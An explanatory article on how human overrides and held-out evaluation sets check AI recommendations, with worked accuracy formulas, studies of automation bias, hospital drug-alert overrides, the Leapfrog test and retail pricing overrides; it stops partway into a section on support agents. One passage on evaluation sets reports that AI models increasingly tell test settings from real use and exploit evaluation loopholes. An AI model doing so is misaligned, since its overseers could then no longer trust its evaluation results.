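# Human override and evaluation sets for AI systems that recommend next actions to people

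## What an override and an evaluation set can each check

Many AI systems recommend actions for a person to take. For example, a hospital program proposes a dose for a doctor to prescribe, or a coding assistant proposes a command for a programmer to run. If the person must decide before the recommendation takes effect, engineers say there is a human in the loop. Organisations rely on two checks to keep people from acting on bad recommendations. Before release, developers test the system on a held-out evaluation set, a collection of cases reserved for testing and not used to build or tune the system. Once the system is in use, the person can override it by doing anything other than what it recommended.

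In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a recommendation relevant to both human override and evaluation sets. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that a written medical scenario was happening to them at home, and to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Most participants first consulted a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two of them typed very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency care, but one was advised to seek that care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

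An evaluation set checks a model before anyone uses it. Three doctors had drafted the scenarios and agreed unanimously on the best course of action in each, so the researchers could put every scenario to every model 60 times and count the replies that matched. On average, 56.3% did. A developer can use such a figure to estimate how often the model will go wrong, and may decide not to release it, but can't use it to predict which user will get the dark-room reply. Once that reply is on the screen, the only check left is the user, who can still call an ambulance but consulted the model because the choice was unclear.

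### The four outcomes

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the person either follows it or overrides it. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right. The correct-override rate, *h*, is the share of wrong recommendations that people override. The mistaken-override rate, *f*, is the share of right recommendations that they override. Noticing an error is often easier than knowing what to do instead, so let *r* be the share of correct overrides that end in the right action.

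Right final actions then come from two places. Either the person leaves a right recommendation alone, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *f*) of all cases, or the person overrides a wrong one and finds the right action, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*hr*. So:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*hr*

provided that overriding a right recommendation always ends in a wrong action.

In an example with 1,000 recommendations, *a* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, 900 actions would be right if everybody followed the system. A reviewer is then added who overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones.

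| | 900 right recommendations | 100 wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer follows | 810 right actions | 40 wrong actions |
| Reviewer overrides | 90 wrong actions | 48 right actions, 12 wrong actions |

The reviewer catches most of the 100 errors and repairs 48 of them, but also mistakenly overrides 90 of the 900 correct recommendations. The total correct is therefore 858, which is 42 fewer than with no review. Review raises the total only if there are fewer mistaken overrides, 900*f*, than the 48 repairs, so the break-even point is *f* ≈ 5.3%.

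| Reviewer | *h* | *f* | Override rate | Right actions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | 900 |
| As above | 0.60 | 0.10 | 15% | 858 |
| Same, but more sparing | 0.60 | 0.02 | 7.8% | 930 |
| Overrides 15% at random | 0.15 | 0.15 | 15% | 777 |

The override rate, the share of all recommendations that people override, is the easiest of these numbers to collect, since software can log it. It is nearly useless on its own, because the first reviewer and the random one have the same override rate but differ by 81 right actions. Measuring *h* and *f* requires a reference answer for each case, from experts or from outcomes, to establish whether the recommendation was right. An evaluation set also needs these reference answers, which are expensive to obtain.

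In general the break-even value of *f* is (1 − *a*)*hr*/*a*, which shrinks quickly as systems improve. With *a* = 0.99 and the same *h* and *r*, a reviewer who overrides more than about one right recommendation in 200 lowers the accuracy. Often more than one action is acceptable, which raises the break-even point. If half of the mistaken overrides land on another acceptable action, it doubles to about 10.7% in the worked example. The formula also counts every mistake as equally bad, so a reviewer who spoils 90 trivial recommendations and stops five lethal ones lowers the accuracy but may well be worth having.

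A single value of *h* also hides differences between kinds of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) sorted people's decisions into the same four outcomes, calling *f* "overcorrection" and 1 − *h* "undercorrection". Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, though the researchers had inserted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong, about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. A reviewer with a good average can therefore miss most errors of one kind, probably the kind that the system's developers also find hard.

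### Building a held-out evaluation set

Developers can at least estimate *a* before anyone relies on the system. How good the estimate is depends on how they built the set.

The test cases have to be independent of the cases that shaped the system, and keeping them in separate files does not ensure this. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) lists ten principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators align their approaches. It counts shared patients, sites and methods of acquiring data as possible sources of dependence between training and test data. If one hospital's scans are in both, a model can score well by relying on features found only in that hospital's scans. Test cases also lose their independence if developers look at the results, adjust the system and test again on the same cases, because they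 are then using those cases to tune the system.

The word "validation" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In machine learning, a "validation set" is commonly the data used for tuning, while for device regulators, validation means evidence that the finished product meets the needs of its intended use. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) advises against using the word in the tuning sense in device development. A reader who sees a "validation accuracy" should check which meaning applies.

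A company that builds a medical product on another firm's language model usually cannot inspect the training text, so it cannot rule out that the text included its test cases. Keeping the cases secret does not stop a model from distinguishing test settings from real use or exploiting loopholes in evaluations. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, reports that models now do both more often.

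Reference answers come from experts or from outcomes. Bean and colleagues relied on three doctors for the right course of action and on four others, who had not seen the scenarios before, for the list of relevant conditions. Expert agreement is quick to get, but the experts can all be wrong. Outcomes avoid this problem but have others. Sometimes they exist only for some decisions. For example, a court never learns what a defendant it detained would have done if free. Outcomes taken from past records also depend on what people did at the time, which may differ from what the system would have recommended.

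An evaluation set needs to cover many kinds of cases because errors tend to cluster in some of them. A set that mirrors ordinary use will contain few rare cases, and errors in some of those can do serious harm. IMDRF asks that the data represent patient groups, disease types, sites and equipment, and that manufacturers disclose the gaps they cannot fill. Developers can add rare cases on purpose, but then they have to report the results for those cases separately or weight them back to their true frequency. Otherwise the overall score will give rare cases too much weight.

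The number of test cases needed depends on how low an error rate the evaluation must establish. A system with a true error rate *p* makes no errors in *n* independent cases with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If a system makes no errors in 300 cases, its error rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without an error.

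That bound applies to the full mix of cases in the set, not to any subgroup. If nine of the 300 patients are children, making no errors on those nine is compatible with an error rate of up to 28% in children. Even the full set leaves considerable uncertainty when the system makes errors. A system that makes 30 errors in 300 cases has an estimated error rate of 10%, with a 95% interval from roughly 7% to 14%. For the reviewer in the worked example, that uncertainty alone means the break-even *f* could be anywhere from 3.6% to 7.8%.

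### The model's score and the team's score

A test of the model alone measures *a*. Final accuracy also depends on *h*, *f* and *r*, which vary with the users, their training, their workload and the screen they see. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, even *a* fell in use because participants had to describe the case to the model themselves. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, and participants included one in their final answer in fewer than 34.5%. The losses were similar in size when participants described the case to the model and when they used its answers. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed.

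The fall was smaller for the course of action, from 56.3% to under 44.2%, and people who used a search engine or their own knowledge did about as well. Examination questions would not have revealed the problem, because in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated participants, played by another LLM, did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted those of real people. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Stronger models could ask better questions and narrow the gap, but a developer would have to test them with people to find out.

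The gap between model and team also appears outside medicine. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.35 standard deviations. The studies vary enormously, many concern writing or other creative work rather than recommendations, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human audits. But an earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of mostly older systems. It also found gains from combining when the human was the stronger partner and losses when the AI was. The formula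 implies roughly this pattern, because a better system leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they might wrongly change.

Regulators, at least in their written guidance, call for assessing the human and the AI as a team in the intended setting, which is one of IMDRF's ten principles. Running a system in shadow mode, where its output on live cases is recorded but shown to nobody, only partly meets this principle, because it tests the system on real cases but does not measure *h*, *f* or *r*.

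### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is following a system's output when available evidence shows it to be wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The idea comes from aviation. Airlines and safety agencies had automated the cockpit to reduce human error, and psychologists began to ask whether the automation caused errors of its own. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka calls acting on a wrong directive an error of commission and missing an unflagged problem an error of omission.

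In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. On six occasions the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation. The students followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of these, so they overrode it about 35% of the time (*h*). On six other occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, and students without it missed 0.18.

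The participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Overall, they did better with it, handling 88.67 of 100 events correctly, against 83.68 without it. These were undergraduates at a desktop computer, but In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article on research into human-AI decisions, also cites a flight simulation in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions. Errors of omission are a problem for overrides because when the system recommends nothing, the person has nothing to refuse, and the case never enters the table of four outcomes.

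Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They also cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. If the finding of this one study holds up, *h* can decline because of the system the clinician is there to check.

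The main example Bengio and colleagues give is the experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions (a lower *h*) when they had to type in the right value. That description is accurate but omits that the requirement also reduced mistaken corrections (a lower *f*). The two effects roughly cancelled. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in the regression analysis. Four of the seven scored suggestions in that experiment were wrong. With a system that is right nine times in ten, the same changes in *h* and *f* could well improve overall accuracy. Bengio and colleagues also write that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, but Beck and colleagues found no such effect when the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

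The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement. The term comes from research on forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people predict, for example, how well business students would do, and then choose whether their bonus should depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in all five studies. People who had watched it make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. Watching a human err had no comparable effect. Participants chose before they saw the forecasts that would count towards the bonus, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about overriding a recommendation already on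 the screen. The In-Mind article suggests another motive, which does apply to individual recommendations, that people responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it and feel that agreeing contributes nothing.

Removing the override would prevent mistaken overrides, but people might then stop using the system. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing some mistaken overrides may therefore be necessary to get people to use the better system at all.

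## Drug-safety alerts in hospital prescribing

Counts of overrides in hospital prescribing go back to 2000, an unusually long record. The doctor types each prescription into an order-entry system, which is part of the electronic patient record. The system checks the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age, diagnoses and laboratory results. It uses a drug knowledge base, a set of rules that the hospital usually buys from a specialist company. One rule might trigger a warning when a doctor prescribes codeine to a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine, a related drug.

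When an order matches a rule, the system shows an alert. Some alerts are only coloured text beside the order. Others interrupt by opening a window and holding the order until the prescriber responds. A "soft stop" lets the prescriber cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and carry on, so it is in effect a recommendation not to give the drug as ordered. A "hard stop" blocks the order.

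Many systems ask prescribers to pick or type a reason when they override an alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. These records are poor evidence of what the prescriber was thinking. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), physicians at a large hospital in Alabama reported seeing so many false alarms that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

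Most drug-safety alert systems follow rules that people wrote and contain no learned model. The evidence still bears on learned systems because the prescriber's part is much the same however the software produces its warnings. A prescriber busy with another task has to judge a warning, knowing how often earlier ones were worth reading. However, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, expect AI-based prescribing support to vary more between hospitals than rules do, because local data differ and a model's performance can drift.

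### How often prescribers override, and how often they are right

Average override rates in the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, looked only at drug interaction alerts and reported a pooled override rate of 79.8%. Rates at some hospitals are well above that. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers two Saudi hospitals where prescribers overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. For inpatients, the hospitals' software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. At the Alabama hospital, prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023.

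To find out whether overrides were right, researchers have experts read the patients' records. An override counts as appropriate if the prescriber had good grounds to go ahead, which means the alert was wrong. Slight, Nanji, Bates and colleagues (2013) did this in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* for drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Even among these prescribers, 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate. Many of the rest exposed patients to sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

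The same group also examined every type of drug alert in outpatient care over three years. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and in a reviewed sample of 600 overrides an average of 53% were appropriate, ranging from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for advice to adjust a prescription for poor kidney function. On the wards of a 793-bed teaching hospital, the group found that about 60% of overrides were appropriate, including 98% of those for duplicate drugs but only 2.2% of those for kidney-related substitutions.

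These studies do not yield the correct-override rate *h* or the mistaken-override rate *f*, because the reviewers looked only at alerts that prescribers had overridden. If the 53% held for all the outpatient overrides, then out of every 1,000 alerts prescribers correctly overrode 279, mistakenly overrode 247 and accepted 474. Whether those 474 alerts were right is unknown, and the answer changes everything:

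| The 474 accepted alerts were | Share of alerts that were right (*a*) | *h* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| all right | 72% | 100% | 34% |
| all wrong | 25% | 37% | 100% |

The truth is presumably nearer the first row, but measuring it requires reviewing accepted alerts too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022), an emergency-department study, reviewed 200 overridden and 182 accepted alerts. Only 28 of the 382 (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed them all unread would have been right about 93% of the time. The 7.3% figure is probably low for the system as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

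The reference answers are also less reliable than they seem. Reviewers within a study usually agree closely, but each team writes its own criteria. Poly and colleagues found that the share of drug-interaction alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% between studies. Some of that range must come from differences in the alerts, and some from differences in the criteria.

### Harm after mistaken overrides

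Five of the 23 studies in that review looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. One of them followed patients in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016 and 2017. Prescribers overrode 88.5% of alerts. Two pharmacists independently judged 2,448 of these overrides and found 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts, then decided whether the drug had injured the patient. They found 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of injury were about six times as high with inappropriate overrides as with appropriate ones.

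That is decent evidence that the experts' judgements reflect real risk to patients, but it rests on 56 injuries. The reviewers classed 52 of these as only possibly due to the drug, and 36 were changes in the heart's electrical rhythm that other studies might not have counted as injuries. The comparison also doesn't show that the alerts protect patients, which would require comparing similar patients with and without them. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review of studies up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patients as unproven. Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues included, only five measured clinical outcomes.

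### Poor alerts or poor attention

When doctors at a hospital override 95% of alerts, the alerts may be useless and rightly dismissed, or doctors may be dismissing good alerts without reading them. The second problem is usually called alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings that comes from receiving too many of little value. A hospital may well have both problems, since useless alerts can lead doctors to ignore good ones.

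The override rate can be very misleading, as data from Brigham and Women's Hospital show. Until 2015 the hospital used its own software, and its staff had tailored the kidney alerts to be as specific as possible. Intensive-care prescribers overrode 74.4% of these alerts, and reviewers found only 27% of those overrides appropriate. The hospital then bought a commercial system. The override rate for kidney alerts rose to 97.1%, but 87.5% of the overrides were appropriate. Half of the overridden kidney alerts in the new system were about electrolytes such as potassium. Most of these were trivial, and the old system had no equivalent alerts. If the reviewed samples are representative, the share of kidney alerts that prescribers mistakenly overrode fell from about 54% to 12% even though the override rate rose. Patients were not necessarily safer, because the new system produced roughly five times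 as many alerts overall.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing override rates across types of alert in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*. If prescribers override every type at about the same high rate, whatever its relevance, fatigue is a likely cause. If the rates differ, prescribers are distinguishing between alerts, though perhaps badly. By this standard, the Boston intensive-care staff were still reading at least some alerts, because they overrode 96.8% of dose alerts but only 2.3% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients.

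The Alabama data look more like fatigue. Prescribers there overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening allergic reactions and 98.9% of the others. But the alerts were also poor. The prescribed drug was the one named in the patient's allergy record in only 9.7% of cases; the rest concerned drugs of the same class or a related group. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the prescribed drug. A doctor who has clicked past hundreds of such warnings has little reason to read the next one carefully, even if it concerns anaphylaxis.

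Researchers rarely measure alert fatigue directly. Ray and colleagues reviewed 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found one that defined fatigue measurably, using the number of alerts as a proxy. They propose measuring it as a lasting fall, from an earlier baseline, in the share of alerts to which prescribers respond appropriately. Nobody has validated this measure yet, and it needs expert review of responses over time, which is expensive. But it would distinguish fatigue, where a doctor has stopped reading alerts, from a system whose alerts were never useful.

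### The Leapfrog test

Studies of overrides miss any dangerous order that the software let through without an alert. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that publishes hospital safety ratings, runs a test for such orders. Experts at Brigham and Women's Hospital and the University of Utah designed the test and took most of its dangerous orders from real cases in which patients were hurt or died.

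The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) set out the procedure. The hospital downloads between 9 and 13 invented patients, each with an age, weight, diagnosis, allergies and laboratory results, and has three hours to enter them into its live system or an exact copy. It then downloads a list of drug orders for these patients. A prescriber who regularly uses the system enters and signs each order, writes down any warning that appears, and cancels the order before entering the next. Staff copy the answers into an online form, which returns a score immediately. This second part also has a three-hour limit.

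The score is the share of dangerous orders that triggered the correct warning, excluding any that the hospital's system does not let a prescriber enter. The test also includes harmless orders, and the Leapfrog Group disqualifies the result if a hospital reports warnings for too many of them, so a hospital cannot pass by claiming that every order set off an alarm. Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders from a larger bank, which makes it hard to tune a system to the test. To meet the standard in Leapfrog's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital must flag at least 60% of the serious errors and enter at least 85% of its inpatient drug orders through the system.

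Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed ten years of test results from 2,314 hospitals. The mean score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Scores reached 85.6% on simple checks, such as whether the patient is allergic to the drug, but only 46.1% on checks that combine the drug with age, diagnosis or laboratory results. Hospitals volunteered for the test, and the researchers kept the better score if a hospital took it twice in a year, so the average American hospital probably performed worse.

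Co and colleagues put recent scores at around 75%, and almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. The test has changed since 2018, notably by dropping the allergy orders that nearly every hospital flagged. That should have lowered scores, so the improvement is probably real. The pass rate has risen faster than scores, though a hospital can pass while missing four in ten of the dangerous orders. According to the Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide*, 66% of hospitals met the standard in 2018 and 90% in 2025.

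Co and colleagues ran the test on a commercial knowledge base before any hospital had installed it. With every alert switched on, it scored 94%. Hospitals using the same product in 2018 averaged 65.7%, with individual scores from 24.2% to 100%. For drugs that are risky in old age, the product flagged every test order, while the hospitals' systems flagged 22% on average. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the product, which has an interest in attributing low scores to hospitals' settings. But scores also varied widely in a group of 16 hospitals run by one organisation with the same products, from 26% to 89% in 2024. A developer's evaluation of the product as shipped would therefore have been a poor guide to the system that a given doctor was using.

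Hospitals have a reason to switch alerts off, because the product interrupts prescribers constantly when every alert is enabled. The test penalises these interruptions only lightly. Apart from the harmless orders, only one of its eight categories covers warnings that could add to alert fatigue if they interrupt the prescriber. In the other seven, a system scores higher by warning more.

The test's largest omission is how prescribers respond to warnings. The person taking the test has to sign every order regardless of warnings, so the test gives full credit for a warning that every doctor in the hospital ignores. If the software flags 75% of dangerous orders and prescribers heed half of those warnings, 37.5% of dangerous orders are stopped. At the pooled override rate for interaction alerts, the figure would be 15%. Doctors may heed the most serious warnings more often, though there is little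 sign of this in the Alabama figures, and pharmacists catch some of the remaining dangerous orders.

Hospitals with better scores seem to have fewer injuries. Co and colleagues cite Leung and colleagues, who found 43% fewer preventable drug injuries for every five-point rise in the score. This is hard to believe as a causal effect, because a 20-point rise would then prevent nearly nine in ten injuries. More likely, hospitals that configure their alerts carefully are also careful in other ways.

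### Using machine learning to remove low-value alerts

Hospitals can reduce the distraction from unimportant alerts by grading alerts by severity, as the language-model assistant AI Consult does in Kenya with traffic-light colours, or by using more of the information in the patient's record. Masud and colleagues propose a simple filter of the second kind that uses no machine learning. In 52% of the allergy alerts they studied, the patient had received the same drug after the allergy was recorded. They estimate that a system could suppress between 52% and 70% of allergy alerts by presuming that the patient tolerates the drug. However, they checked only which drugs patients had been given and did not review charts for reactions. When prescribers override nearly every alert, a second dose may show only that someone overrode the first alert too, not that the patient tolerated the drug.

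Some developers instead train a model on how prescribers respond to alerts, then hide the ones prescribers would probably dismiss. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review of work on preventing drug injuries, reports that this has proved feasible in single-site studies. The difficulty is that this method treats prescribers' responses as the correct answers. A model trained on the Alabama responses would learn to hide almost every allergy alert, including those for anaphylaxis, and would still score very well at predicting what prescribers do.

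MedAware, a commercial machine-learning product, looks for prescriptions that are likely to be errors rather than starting from the existing alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel it produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the older rule-based system, and that these were five times more clinically relevant. At two Boston centres, reviewers checked a random sample of its alerts against patients' charts and judged 79.7% clinically valid, far better than most of the rule-based systems described above. MedAware also found problems the rules had missed. The existing software would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's alerts at the Boston centres.

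But the reviewers checked only the alerts that MedAware gave, and the danger of giving fewer alerts is that important ones are missed. If "five times more relevant" means that the share of relevant alerts was five times as high, a hundredfold cut in alerts leaves about a twentieth as many relevant ones. Some of the lost relevant alerts may have been unimportant, but reviewers would have to examine them to know.

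There is little evidence on the missing alerts. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes HELIOT, a prototype that reads the free-text history of a patient's reactions before deciding whether to warn. It avoided more false alarms and caught more real dangers than conventional rules did, but it was tested on synthetic patients. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) took a more direct approach, tracking prescribing before and after a hospital removed alerts by hand. This can reveal whether doctors start writing the orders that the alerts used to warn against, but it could easily miss a rare, serious error.

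A hospital could get better evidence by running the filter in shadow mode and having experts review a random sample of the alerts it would have hidden. The sample would need thousands of alerts, because the most important ones are rare. Co and colleagues also want hospitals to test AI prescribing tools at least once a year, using a test like Leapfrog's. Such a test would show whether a filter had hidden the warnings for orders known to be lethal.

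## Next-best-action advice in retail and customer service

Shops and call centres can measure the results of following or overriding a recommendation by profit, or by the number of customers' problems an agent solves per hour. This is easier than evaluating overrides of prescribing alerts, where researchers need experts to decide whether an override was right, or of bail recommendations, where no such figure exists.

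Next-best-action software recommends what an employee should do next for a customer. It starts with a list of permitted actions, such as offering a discount, proposing an upgrade or doing nothing. A model scores each action, typically by multiplying its estimated chance of success by the value of success. A 10% chance of selling an upgrade that earns £200 scores £20, so it ranks above a 50% chance of a renewal that earns £30, which scores £15. The employee sees the top one or two actions and may ignore them.

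Stocking and pricing tools work in much the same way, except that they choose among quantities or prices. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms price the vast majority of products and managers can override the algorithms. Firms allow overrides because managers may know something missing from the data. A company that measures profit can weight each override by how much money it made or lost, whereas the formula for final accuracy counts all mistakes equally.

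### Merchants and stocking decisions

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, measured how the power to override software affected profit at a retailer of replacement car parts. The software flagged products for removal from particular stores. Merchants, the employees who decide what the stores stock, could override it by keeping a flagged product in the store.

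The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. For each product, a random 15% of the stores followed the software regardless of the merchant's opinion, and the other 85% followed the merchant's decision. The researchers compared the two groups' profits after subtracting the cost of holding stock. Because every product was in both groups, differences between popular and slow-selling products could not explain the result.

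Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. In most of the researchers' statistical checks, the gain per store on a growing product was two and a half to four times the loss on a mature or declining one. The average was still negative, presumably because growing products were a small minority. A growing product has a short sales history, so the software has little data to learn from, but a merchant might know, for example, that a popular car model is reaching the age at which a certain part fails.

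Five years later, an experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let 24 merchants change the demand forecasts that an algorithm used to set stock levels. Profit was 4.92% higher than when the algorithm ran without their changes. The merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, so a manager who saw only the override rate might have concluded that the merchants were rejecting a good system.

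An appendix to the paper derives the condition under which such changes make forecasts more accurate. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the amount by which the merchant changes it. The variance of the new error is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The merchant's changes always add their own variance, var(η), to the variance of the forecast error. They reduce the total only if they offset the software's errors strongly enough that cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η). In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the error variance fell by 1,768. A merchant with real knowledge can still make forecasts worse if the adjustments are too noisy.

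Kesavan and colleagues ranked the 17,476 products by the gross margin each had earned in the previous year, and the top fifth accounted for 97% of the net gain. Merchants lost money on products between the 10th and 40th percentiles. They again did especially well with growing products, which makes the similar finding from the earlier experiment more credible.

Merchants in the earlier experiment replaced the software's decision, while those in the later one corrected only an input to its calculation. That may explain the opposite results, but the two experiments can't establish this because removing a product from a store and setting its stock level are different decisions. Letting people correct an input might also reduce algorithm aversion, as letting them modify forecasts did in the research by Dietvorst and colleagues.

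The later experiment also shows a weakness of evaluation sets that measure forecast accuracy. Merchants added more profit on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, but they did not improve the forecasts measurably more for the large suppliers' products. A developer who scored the system by its forecasting error on held-out sales figures would have missed the difference in profit.

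### Markdown prices at Zara

The fashion chain Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country sets the prices, usually every week. In 2008 Zara tested software that recommended the prices expected to bring in the most revenue, and clearance revenue in the two pilot countries rose by 5.8%. The company then introduced the software elsewhere but let the country managers override it. Their pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

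*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that during the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of the pricing software's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where a franchise partner did. When managers deviated, they usually set a lower price than the software recommended. The median recommended price cut was zero, while the median cut managers made was 19.9%.

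The likely reason is that managers were still following their old routine. Before the software arrived, they cut a product's price if it was selling too slowly to sell out by the end of the sale. They also liked to merge groups of products into a single price category, which left them fewer prices to set. Neither habit maximises revenue, since keeping prices higher and leaving some stock unsold can earn more.

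The pattern of overrides fits this explanation. In countries with Zara-owned stores, each extra week's worth of stock raised the probability of an override by 0.9 percentage points, and each extra price category raised it by 2.6 points. In franchise countries, extra stock had a similar effect, but extra categories made overrides slightly less likely. Managers there may have been glad to leave the larger task to the software. The screen probably encouraged the old routine, because Zara had modelled it on the earlier reports and displayed stock and sales speed prominently.

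Zara changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it added revenue to date as a share of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. This had no detectable effect on how often managers followed the software. In summer 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, which gave managers a way to judge whether a score of, say, 43 was good. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in the other countries.

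This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because all managers received each change at the same time and the comparison group had helped design the changes. The franchise managers who had followed the software least increased their adherence by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7. Some of that convergence could be chance, because people with extreme scores in one season tend to be closer to the average in the next.

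Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also measured whether managers followed the recommendations, but did not establish which overrides lost money. The 2008 pilot is the main evidence that the software's prices were better. If those prices were better, mistaken markdowns could be costly, because Zara does not allow a price to rise again during the sale, so each one limits what the software can recommend in every later week.

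### Suggested replies for support agents

A customer-support assistant follows a live chat and suggests what the agent might type next. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied one that a large American software company gave to agents who answered technical questions from small businesses. The assistant's developer had adapted an early GPT model using past conversations, labelled by outcome and by whether a top agent had handled them. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore.

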